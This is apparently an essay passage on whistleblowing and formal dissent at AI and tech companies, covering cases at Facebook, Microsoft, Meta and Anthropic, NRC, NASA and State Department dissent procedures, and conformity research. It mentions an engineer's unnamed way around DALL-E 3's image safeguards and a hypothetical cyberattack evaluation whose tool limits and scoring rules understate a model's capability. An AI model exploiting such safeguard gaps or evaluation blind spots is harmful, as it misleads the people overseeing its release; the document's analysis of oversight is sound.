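Frances Haugen was a product manager on the Facebook team that worked on election misinformation. She had access to internal research on the harm the company's products caused, including Instagram's effects on teenagers. She told British parliamentarians in October 2021 that she had repeatedly warned that critical teams were understaffed. Facebook dissolved her team after the 2020 election, and she concluded that it would not invest enough in safety unless outsiders forced it to.

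Before leaving in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages, which she gave to the SEC and The Wall Street Journal. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that it was "just not true" that Facebook put profit before safety. The company also stressed she had worked there for less than two years and had not attended decision meetings with top executives. The documents showed what Facebook's researchers had found, but they could not settle whether executives had deliberately misled investors, as she alleged.

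Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram in September 2021, after the newspaper's first stories. AIWI also credits Haugen's testimony with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. That is plausible for some details, but the European Commission had already proposed its law in December 2020, and the British government had published its draft in May 2021. Both laws are now in force and would probably exist without her.

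### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer used. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He did, and then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

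He wrote to US senators in January 2024. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He said the tool produced violent and sexualised images even from harmless requests, and that Microsoft had refused to withdraw it or label it as unsuitable for children.

Microsoft said it had robust internal channels for such concerns and appreciated employees' testing. OpenAI said the technique he reported did not bypass its safety systems. Within days of his March letter, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he and journalists had used. It had known about his concerns for three months, so the publicity probably prompted it to act.

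Later accounts disagree about how much changed. AIWI records "changes to product", while *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) says that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the tool without significant changes. Both can be right, because blocking a few prompts is much less than Jones had asked for. Neither account reports any action by the FTC. AIWI still listed Jones as a Microsoft employee in March 2026.

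### The leaked chatbot rules at Meta

In August 2025 Reuters published passages from a Meta document of about 200 pages, which an unnamed employee had disclosed. The document allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, Meta's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document. An employee who objected would therefore have had to complain to people who had signed off on the rules.

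Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It told Reuters that the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them. The attorneys general of 44 states wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. It is unclear whether anyone at Meta had objected to the passages internally. The source is still anonymous, so nobody outside knows what consequences, if any, they faced for the disclosure.

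This is the clearest case here of a disclosure changing a decision. The rule was in writing, Meta could not plausibly deny it, and removing it was easy.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

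Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he found the company's safety efforts sincere, but had come to believe that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

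None of these articles reports whether he first raised this with a manager. An internal channel could have done little to help him anyway, since nobody at Anthropic could order its competitors to slow down.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Fortune. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here". Speaking for himself and not the company, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His response shows that an Anthropic employee can say such things in public and that the company's leaders had almost certainly heard Coxon's argument before.

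Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described Coxon as a whistleblower who gave up his equity. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, though, and no stock vested until staff had been there for six. He gave up shares he would have earned by staying two more months, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had risked shares he had already earned at OpenAI.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. KJZZ presents this as a response to general safety concerns. The Hugging Face attack and a staff letter that July had already put both companies under pressure, so no one can say how much Coxon contributed. Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development, but Sanders had already been calling for AI safeguards.

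### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Whom they told first | Company's reply | What changed afterwards | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Facebook | Managers and executives | Disputed her account of its priorities | Facebook removed both networks after about a year or more | Lost her job and refused $64,000 |
| Haugen, Facebook | Colleagues at Facebook, about understaffing | Denied putting profit before safety | Facebook paused the children's Instagram | Had already resigned |
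| Jones, Microsoft | Microsoft, then OpenAI | Pointed to its internal channels | Microsoft blocked some prompts | Kept his job |
| Unnamed employee, Meta | Not established | Confirmed the document and called the passages erroneous | Meta removed the passages | Not known |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Not established | No immediate comment | Nothing clearly due to him | Left his job and unvested equity |

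The companies changed specific things that a journalist could check, such as a prompt, a page or a paragraph. None publicly accepted the broader charge that its priorities were wrong, perhaps because the charge was mistaken or because accepting it would have been much harder.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

AIWI found more than 70 known whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026. Six of the published cases involve named whistleblowers, and 16 involve anonymous sources. AIWI worked from public records and news reports, and invited the named whistleblowers to check their accounts. It did not contact the companies, so the collection is useful for learning what insiders allege but represents the companies' side poorly.

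The six named cases are Haugen; Jones; Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories, counted as one case; Lukasz Krupski at Tesla; and Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru, both at Google. AIWI finds that most of them first raised the matter internally. It classifies four that way and treats Haugen and the Right to Warn group as purely external. Haugen's testimony about understaffing suggests that five would be a fairer count, but the sample is small either way.

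AIWI also reports that every named case had some impact on the company, but it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and a company can be scrutinized without changing anything. It credits the Right to Warn case with significantly influencing SB 53, though it concedes in its newsletter that the direct link is unknown.

Personal outcomes vary more. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability. Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published its collection.

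The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient, automated testing. In another, former employees of X and xAI told The Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the companies' AI tools could produce sexual images of children. They said the safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

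AIWI lists a French police raid on xAI's offices among the consequences of these disclosures. The raid came soon after the Post's story, but prosecutors in Paris had already been investigating X for about a year.

AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than reporting by named people. The comparison is weak because several of the 16 cases did not come from anonymous staff of AI companies. One came from a former Pentagon contracting official, another partly from federal employees, and a third from the named leaders of non-profits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. AIWI also attributes six of the cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its own list contains seven and six, respectively.

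Anonymous sources also face a new risk. A single unnamed person told The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. According to this person, the team gave it news articles, and it identified which employees had access to the leaked information. If this is accurate, an investigator can now narrow down the possible sources in minutes, which used to take days of reading.

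### What staff say in surveys

In 2026 AIWI began a survey, designed with Coventry University, of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns they might raise, what would stop them and which channels they would use. AIWI promised a report, but its *Research and News* page listed none in July 2026, so there is no published sample size or figure for awareness or trust.

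AIWI cannot easily confirm that its anonymous respondents work at these companies. It recruits through channels where it has some idea of who will see the link, asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also monitors metadata about how people complete the survey, although the page describing this monitoring promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean only that it does not record identifying data, but it should say so clearly, because respondents have reason to worry about being traced.

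Preliminary results exist from an earlier AIWI survey. Karl Koch, the organisation's founder, described them in 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview:

- 55% of respondents worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed.
- Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
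- All of them had little or no confidence that the government would understand or act on a report.

The reliability of these percentages depends on how many people answered. If 11 of 20 people did not know about their company's policy, the true share among similar staff could plausibly be between 34% and 74%. With 110 of 200, the range would be 48% to 62%. AIWI also distributed the survey partly through its own network, and people who know a whistleblowing group probably know more about the subject than their colleagues do, so the true share who do not know about their company's policy could be higher than the survey found.

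The answers about judging risks are the most useful for companies. An engineer who doesn't trust her judgement needs an expert to consult before she needs a hotline. A respondent quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an AIWI post, found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's procedures. Publishing the policy would solve that problem at almost no cost.

### Why public cases are a biased sample

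A reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that sources usually come to the media as a last resort, after raising the matter informally and then trying an official channel without success. This is a good description of the people a reporter meets, but like the studies of lawsuits, it leaves out employees whose companies listened. It also leaves out those too frightened to speak to anyone.

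Suppose that at each of two companies, 100 employees have a serious concern over several years:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 | 60 |
| Report it, and the company deals with it | 80 | 10 |
| Report it, and the company does not | 10 | 30 |
| Go public after an internal report fails | 2 | 2 |

Company A's internal channel fails 10 of the 90 people who report a concern (11%), and Company B's fails 30 of 40 (75%). Company B still has only two public cases, the same number as Company A, because its staff are more afraid. The internal channel failed in all four cases, so someone who collected only public cases could not tell the companies apart.

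Some people keep quiet. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that one in three American workers would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences. The firm represents whistleblowers and surveyed people in all industries, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI developers. Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (2024) describes a government-commissioned report in which workers at leading AI companies expressed serious safety concerns, though almost none of them had spoken publicly under their own names.

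Other warnings become public only by chance. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the early safeguards ineffective, so he told the board. By his account, OpenAI then dropped him from the project. If he had not later chosen to talk about it, no collection of cases could have included his.

Better data would have to start from all serious safety concerns, including those that never became scandals. An independent survey organisation could draw a random sample from a company's full staff list and ask each person whether they had had such a concern in the past year, whom they told and what happened. The company would supply the list but never see individual answers. If 500 people replied and 10% had had a concern, the estimated share who kept silent would rest on only 50 people and could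 be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Pooling samples of that size from five companies would reduce the error to about six points.

The survey would not show whether a company had been right to reject a concern. Outside experts would need to judge that by reading a random sample of closed reports, including those the company considered trivial, and checking whether its answers addressed the concerns. Companies may resist even modest research. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

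### Open letters by staff

Individual reports usually give a company or the public new facts, as the Meta document did, while collective letters rarely do, because hundreds of people can sign only what all of them are free to say. A collective letter shows how many people care about an issue and, sometimes, how many might leave the company. Signing with others also makes it harder for the company to single out one person for punishment.

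The best evidence that such letters can work comes from Google in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. Later that year, staff also protested against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Poulson resigned over Dragonfly after seeking answers internally for about a month, and Google eventually ended the project. The Maven protest's effect did not last, since Google has returned to military work and lost more researchers over it in 2026.

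In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within five days of being fired. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. But the employees were defending their chief executive, and few safety concerns will get that much support from staff.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to interpret. It argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks. More than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed it, including Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn. According to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed it. An engineer risks little by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed. The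 letter was more a joint appeal for coordination that no company could achieve alone than a protest against management.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that pressure from staff and the public works because companies fear losing talent. He discusses a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately and that would have limited states' power over AI developers. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. But Wiblin says the promised changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not let them halt the training of a dangerous model. It is unclear how much of the pressure came from Anthropic's staff.

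A letter would not much help the reviewer who thinks her panel has misjudged the cyberattack results. She could not show the results to most of her colleagues, and those who signed would be vouching for her instead of checking her argument. Even from 300 signatures, the directors could not learn whether the model had failed because it lacked simple tools.

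## Formal dissent procedures and experiments on dissent

Some government agencies let a single specialist add a signed objection to the record of a decision and require a senior official to answer it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has very detailed rules for this. NASA strengthened its own rules after losing two space shuttles, and the State Department has had a channel for dissenting diplomats since 1971.

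### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the rubber rings in the rocket joints would not seal in the cold, and recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their data during a conference call. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. A joint failed and all seven crew members died. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing opposition.

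In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the space shuttle *Columbia*'s left wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the assessment, wrote an email calling this "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to the managers because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. The wing failed on re-entry, killing all seven people aboard. The accident board found that managers had left engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe.

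If NASA had required launch recommendations to include every unresolved objection, the officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch would have known that Thiokol's engineers objected. That rule would not have helped Rocha, the *Columbia* engineer, who needed a way to go past his managers without seeming disloyal. Nobody can be sure that either warning would have saved the astronauts.

### Refusing to sign at the NRC

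NRC staff "concur" on a draft document by signing it before the agency issues it. In Management Directive 10.158, NRC (2020) lets an employee file a non-concurrence if she wrote the draft, contributed to it, had the task of reviewing it, or is on the list of people who must sign. Contractors cannot use the process. She must normally have tried to settle the matter informally. It then works as follows:

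1. She tells her supervisor and the official who will issue the document, and normally files a form within five business days. It gives her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work and her proposed alternatives. She can ask for a written evaluation.
2. Her supervisor reads the form, adds comments if she asked for an evaluation, and may join her objection.
3. A senior manager above the issuing official oversees the review and appoints a neutral coordinator.
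4. The coordinator agrees a summary of the dispute with her, then writes an evaluation that an independent reader could follow.
5. The completed form goes to everyone on the signature list, including those who have already signed. They can withdraw their signatures.
6. The senior manager approves the evaluation, and only then does the official issue the document. In rare cases he can issue it sooner, after coordinating with the director of the office that runs the process.

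The process has no fixed deadline and follows the document's schedule. Managers should extend that schedule if necessary, and they may not blame the employee for the delay. Anyone who retaliates can be disciplined, but the employee still has to do any work the final decision assigns her.

The fifth step is especially useful because it lets colleagues who signed before hearing the objection reconsider. The third step is a weakness because a manager one level above the issuing official may be just as eager to release the document.

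The form normally stays with the final document for as long as the agency keeps that document, and all NRC staff can usually read the form. The employee can ask to have it made public, but managers decide. If the document goes to the agency's commissioners, the form must go too. In a paper on reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how to screen inspection findings.

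If the employee changes her mind and signs, the final document does not show that she ever objected, although the form stays in the archive. This rule may make it easier for her to back down, but it makes the record less useful, because someone who reads only the decision will not learn what the doubt was or what resolved it. An AI developer that copied the process should keep a reference to the form in the final document.

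### Challenging a decision the NRC has already made

Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion. In Management Directive 10.159, NRC (2023) sets a goal of 135 business days for a decision, or about 27 weeks:

| Stage | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 |
| Appointing a panel | 10 |
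| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |

The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the author can supply. The chair normally comes from another office. No member should have authority over the author and, as far as possible, none should have helped form the disputed position. Panel members should not consider the author's qualifications or possible motives.

However, the panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and can reject the panel's conclusions with an explanation. Employees, but not contractors, then have 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency aims to complete an appeal within another 77 business days, so the whole process can take more than ten months even if everyone meets the goals.

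The directive does not automatically suspend the disputed position while the dissent is under review, though senior officials are supposed to act if the danger appears immediate. Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013 arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The plant kept running during the review, and the agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014.

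An author who wants confidentiality can have a manager submit the opinion for her, but the program does not accept anonymous opinions. The agency keeps the file for 30 years. As with a non-concurrence, the author can ask the agency to make the file public, and managers decide whether to do so.

These rules may have changed since then. In March 2026, the NRC introduced a revised program intended to resolve cases faster, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

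### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA's rules for space flight programs give team members three choices when they hear a decision: agree with it, disagree but support it fully, or dissent formally. The dissenter decides whether the issue is important enough for a formal dissent, but she needs a sound rationale. She and those who disagree with her write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, both positions and their recommendations. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and write it up later.

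The dissenter receives the manager's decision in writing, and it becomes part of the program's record. A dissatisfied dissenter can appeal level by level up to the NASA Administrator. The rules call for a timely decision but set no specific deadline. A dissent does not automatically stop work.

The joint memo is a good idea because it forces both sides to separate facts from judgements before a manager sees the dispute. Thiokol's managers would have found it harder to drop their engineers' objection if the engineers had needed to approve the account that went to NASA.

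After *Columbia*, NASA also created technical authorities, who are senior engineering, safety and medical staff with funding and reporting lines separate from the programs they oversee. They are sometimes overruled. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam could still break off its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, chose to launch, reasoning that if the foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. *Discovery* returned safely, but that does not show that the objectors overestimated the risk. Unlike the officials in 1986, Griffin knew of the objections and gave a reason for overruling them that others could examine.

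### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual lets staff who are US citizens use the Dissent Channel for disagreements about foreign policy that they cannot raise fully and in time through ordinary routes. The channel does not cover misconduct or personnel complaints. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, acknowledges a message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The Secretary and a few other senior officials receive copies. The disputed policy stays in force while officials consider the message. The manual forbids reprisals and allows the department to discipline anyone who reveals an author's name or message to unauthorised people.

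In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They sent their cable on 13 July, and Kabul fell on 15 August, before even the shortest normal deadline for a reply, 30 working days, had passed. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told Congress that he had read the cable, responded to it and taken it into account. But the normal deadline was far too long for such an urgent warning, and it would also be too long for an AI researcher objecting to a release planned for the following week.

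### Which features matter most

| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion | NASA formal dissent | State Department Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | If the author asks for one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer outside the chain of command | No | Panel usually is, decision-maker may not be | Only if a technical authority is involved | Yes, but advises the Secretary who sets the policy |
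| Appeal | No, but the author can later file a Differing Professional Opinion | Yes, for employees | Yes, up to the Administrator | No formal appeal |
| Decision waits | Normally | No | Not automatically | No |
| Public release | If managers agree | If managers agree | Not automatic | Confidential |

A written answer takes little effort and makes an argument harder to ignore. It is of limited use if it arrives after the decision, which makes the NRC's normal rule against issuing a document before the evaluation is finished especially important. An appeal adds less if the next manager up approved the original decision. In a dispute about severe risk, an independent specialist's report before release would be more useful than three levels of appeal afterwards.

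The case for publication is less clear. Blinken resisted giving the Kabul cable to Congress because he feared that diplomats would stop using the channel. Members of a House committee eventually read a redacted copy. His concern was reasonable, because people write more candidly when they do not expect their words to be published, but an agency that controls who sees a dissent can also suppress it.

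Legislators can ask for the NRC's dissent records by name. In September 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray requested every non-concurrence and Differing Professional Opinion on the agency's current reforms, with management's responses, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The reforms cover 47 regulations, and the staff's objections could show the legislators which to examine first. AI developers could adopt a similar compromise by giving dissent records to their boards and regulators without publishing them.

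### Asch's experiments on conformity

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each student sat with a group of people who secretly worked for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the whole group gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds, while people judging alone almost never made a mistake.

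When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. Even an ally who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to about 9%. Students who could write their answers privately also made far fewer errors. These results suggest that reviewers should write down their own assessments before they hear the majority's, and that one recorded objection can make it easier for others to admit their doubts.

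Later repeats of Asch's test gave different results. Perrin and Spencer (1980) tested British engineering, mathematics and chemistry students and got one conforming answer in 396. Franzen and Mader (2023) tested 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's, but the rate fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. AI researchers may resist conforming, as the British students did, when a question is as easy as the length of a line, but they could be less sure of themselves when the evidence is ambiguous and their bosses want to release the model.

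### Dissent when people hold different information

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) studied whether disagreement helps a group reach the right answer. They gave 135 groups of three people a hiring decision with four candidates. Each member received different information, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate.

Only about 7% of three-person groups found the best candidate when all their members began by favouring the same wrong one. That rose to about a quarter when the members initially disagreed but none favoured the best candidate, and to about 60% when one member favoured the best candidate from the start. Disagreement helped mainly by making the groups discuss the information more intensively.

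The percentages are imprecise because each version of the experiment had only about 27 groups. The experiment also had a known right answer, which a dispute about a model's dangers often lacks. Still, the middle result is important for companies because it shows that a mistaken objection can improve a decision by making people examine what they know. Managers therefore shouldn't judge a dissenter only by whether she turned out to be right.

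In later experiments, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people paid less attention to new information if they first learned which option the others preferred. A review panel should therefore discuss its evidence before members announce how they intend to vote.

### Can a company appoint a dissenter?

A company could ask someone to argue against each release as a devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that had a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to argue the same position. Genuine dissent led people to think of more and better solutions. In a related experiment, also from 2001, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to produce more arguments for what they already believed.

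These experiments measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions, not the quality of their decisions. But Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found, among 201 employees and managers, that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference.

An assigned critic is still better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups of business students using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. An AI developer should therefore appoint a critic when a panel is unanimous, but not as a substitute for hearing someone who really disagrees. Otherwise the critic may be routinely heard and ignored, as Lyndon Johnson's official doubters on Vietnam were.

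### Do these procedures slow decisions?

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argues that differing views should not consume disproportionate resources. This is a fair concern. If three panel members each spent a quarter of their time on a case for 75 business days, they would use about 56 working days in total. Ten cases a year would take the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, not counting the time of the author and decision-maker.

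Few staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its non-concurrence process, which can delay a document. An NRC chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with thousands of employees. The NRC also limits repeated filings by refusing to reconsider an issue it has already dealt with unless there is significant new information. An AI company could settle minor disputes with a one-page reply and reserve independent panels for severe risks.

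The larger cost may come from delaying a valuable release over an objection that proves wrong. A ten-day delay could cost an AI developer millions of dollars in sales. The developer should still review objections before release, but the possible loss is a good reason to set a short deadline and to let a senior executive overrule an objection in writing if waiting would do more harm.

### Do they collect complaints without effect?

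Critics can cite many cases in which formal dissent did not change the decision. In 2016, 51 American diplomats used the Dissent Channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. Peck also lost his case over Diablo Canyon.

A low success rate does not show that a dissent procedure is failing, because most objections may be wrong. A more informative measure is whether the answers addressed the arguments and whether anyone changed a test, a safeguard or a sentence as a result. The NRC has examined its own procedures repeatedly. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* audited the program for differing opinions, and NRC's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002), by a group of managers and a union representative, assessed its effectiveness. NRC Office of the Inspector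 General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* later recommended that management define its expectations and explain them to staff. This matters because staff are unlikely to trust a procedure if their managers do not know how it should work.

### Do they mark out the people who use them?

The risk of retaliation is the most serious objection, since dissenters normally sign their names. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, and his colleagues sent a telegram protesting their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon had Blood removed from his post. When about a thousand State Department employees signed a dissent against a travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave.

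Both NRC directives forbid reprisals and require managers to act on complaints about them. The Differing Professional Opinion rules also forbid managers to count participation against someone in an appraisal. These rules do not remove the fear of reprisals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* cites a survey in which 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the two procedures. It compares this figure with one from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. The NRC had kept that plant shut until spring 2004, partly because its owner had not done enough to restore a proper safety culture. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the NRC had no obvious reason to be complacent about its own staff's willingness to raise concerns.

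Companies could reduce the risk to dissenters by asking every member of a review panel to write a short opinion, so that no one has to request a special form to disagree. They should also check each dissenter's pay, projects and appraisals a year later.

### The disputed threshold under the NRC's procedure

Suppose an AI developer adopts the NRC's rules, and the panel in the disputed-threshold case drafts a finding that the developer's new model is not good enough at cyberattacks to need extra safeguards. The model passed 18 of 60 exercises, and the company's threshold is 30. One reviewer refuses to sign because she blames 28 of the 42 failures on a lack of simple tools.

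She has five business days to complete the form. She lists the 28 exercises, predicts that the model will pass 20 of them with the tools, and proposes a rerun. If she is right, it will pass 38 exercises in total and cross the threshold. The coordinator gets both sides to agree that the dispute is about why the model failed and that the rerun would be good evidence, and the finding is put on hold.

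| | Exercises passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Original test | 18 |
| Company's threshold | 30 |
| Reviewer's prediction with tools | 38 |
| Result with tools | 27 |

The model passes nine of the 28 exercises, so it stays below the threshold, as the majority had said. But the original test had badly understated what the model could do. The coordinator sends the result to everyone who signed. One colleague withdraws his signature because a small improvement could now take the model over the threshold. The reviewer still objects because a real attacker could make many more attempts. The senior manager answers her in writing, and the company's directors receive the finding, her objection and the reply together. Without the procedure, they would have read that the model passed 18 exercises.

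The example went well partly because a small experiment could test her claim. If the two sides had disagreed about how many attempts a real attacker would make, the coordinator might have had only their opinions to record. The senior manager might also have been responsible for getting the model released. The company should therefore give the case, before the release rather than after it, to a specialist who took no part in the finding and was chosen the way the NRC chooses its panels.

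The NRC's 135 business days would be far too slow for that. Ten business days would usually be enough to repeat a set of exercises and write a short report. If the company released the model first but ran it on its own servers, it could still restrict access while a panel considered her objection. It could not recall published weights, so their release should wait until she has an answer.

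## Keeping disagreement visible in AI research records

In the NRC example, the directors read the reviewer's objection because the procedure kept it attached to the finding. Without such a rule, an objection reaches the board only if it stays in the text through several rewrites.

### From test logs to a system card

A company with no dissent procedure could run the same cyberattack test. The model would make ten attempts at each of the 60 exercises, and the company would log all 600. The logs would show every command the model tried and every error it encountered, but no director would read them.

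An analyst scoring the logs counts an exercise as passed if the model succeeded in at least five of its ten attempts. By that rule, the model passed 18 of 60 exercises, below the threshold of 30. It succeeded between one and four times in another 13. An attacker may need only one success, and if one success counts as a pass, the model passed 31. A reader who sees only "18 of 60" cannot tell that the analyst could have chosen a rule that put the model over the threshold.

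A colleague reviewing her draft then comments that 28 of the 42 failures came from a lack of simple tools. The analyst adds a sentence about "limitations of the test setup" and marks the comment as resolved, which hides it. The next reader sees neither the number 28 nor the reviewer's name, although nobody has acted in bad faith.

The decision memo is even shorter. Executives read in it that the panel "considered the test's limitations and found the model below the threshold", which is true but omits that a panel member disagreed. Lawyers check the published system card for anything that could mislead the public, and they may cut a sentence about a dissenting reviewer because it could help someone sue. Other staff choose which results to publish, and they can easily leave out an ambiguous test.

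Many companies delete chat messages and old drafts after a set period, partly to limit what a court can demand, and this can remove the remaining record of a disagreement. If that period is 90 days and an attack happens in the fifth month, investigators may find the logs and the system card but not the messages or drafts that connected them.

A company could prevent most of this loss by carrying one line from each document into the next, stating who disagreed, about what, and where to find their reasons.

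### How an average hides a split

Suppose nine reviewers estimate the chance that releasing the model will lead to a serious cyberattack within a year. Seven put it at 2% and two at 30%.

| Way of combining the forecasts | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.9% |
| Mean | 8.2% |

The median forecast is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the two worried reviewers had said 90% instead of 30%. The mean is (7 × 2% + 2 × 30%) / 9, or 8.2%, which none of the nine believes. It would also be 8.2% if all nine had agreed on that figure, so the mean alone doesn't show whether reviewers disagreed. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead, which reduces the pull of the high estimates. If the company's limit were 5%, the model would pass under the median and the geometric mean of the odds but fail under the mean, so the company should choose its method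 before anyone submits a forecast.

The split is often more useful to a director than any average. If the two worried reviewers are the only ones who have worked in offensive security, she should ask what they have noticed. If they misread the question and included minor attacks, a short conversation would resolve the disagreement. The seven low forecasts may also be weaker evidence than seven independent opinions, because those reviewers may all have relied on the same analyst's summary.

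Reporting the split means only that the memo records "seven at 2%, two at 30%" and gives both sets of reasons. It does not oblige the company to act on the highest forecast, because any reviewer could then stop a release by writing down a large number.

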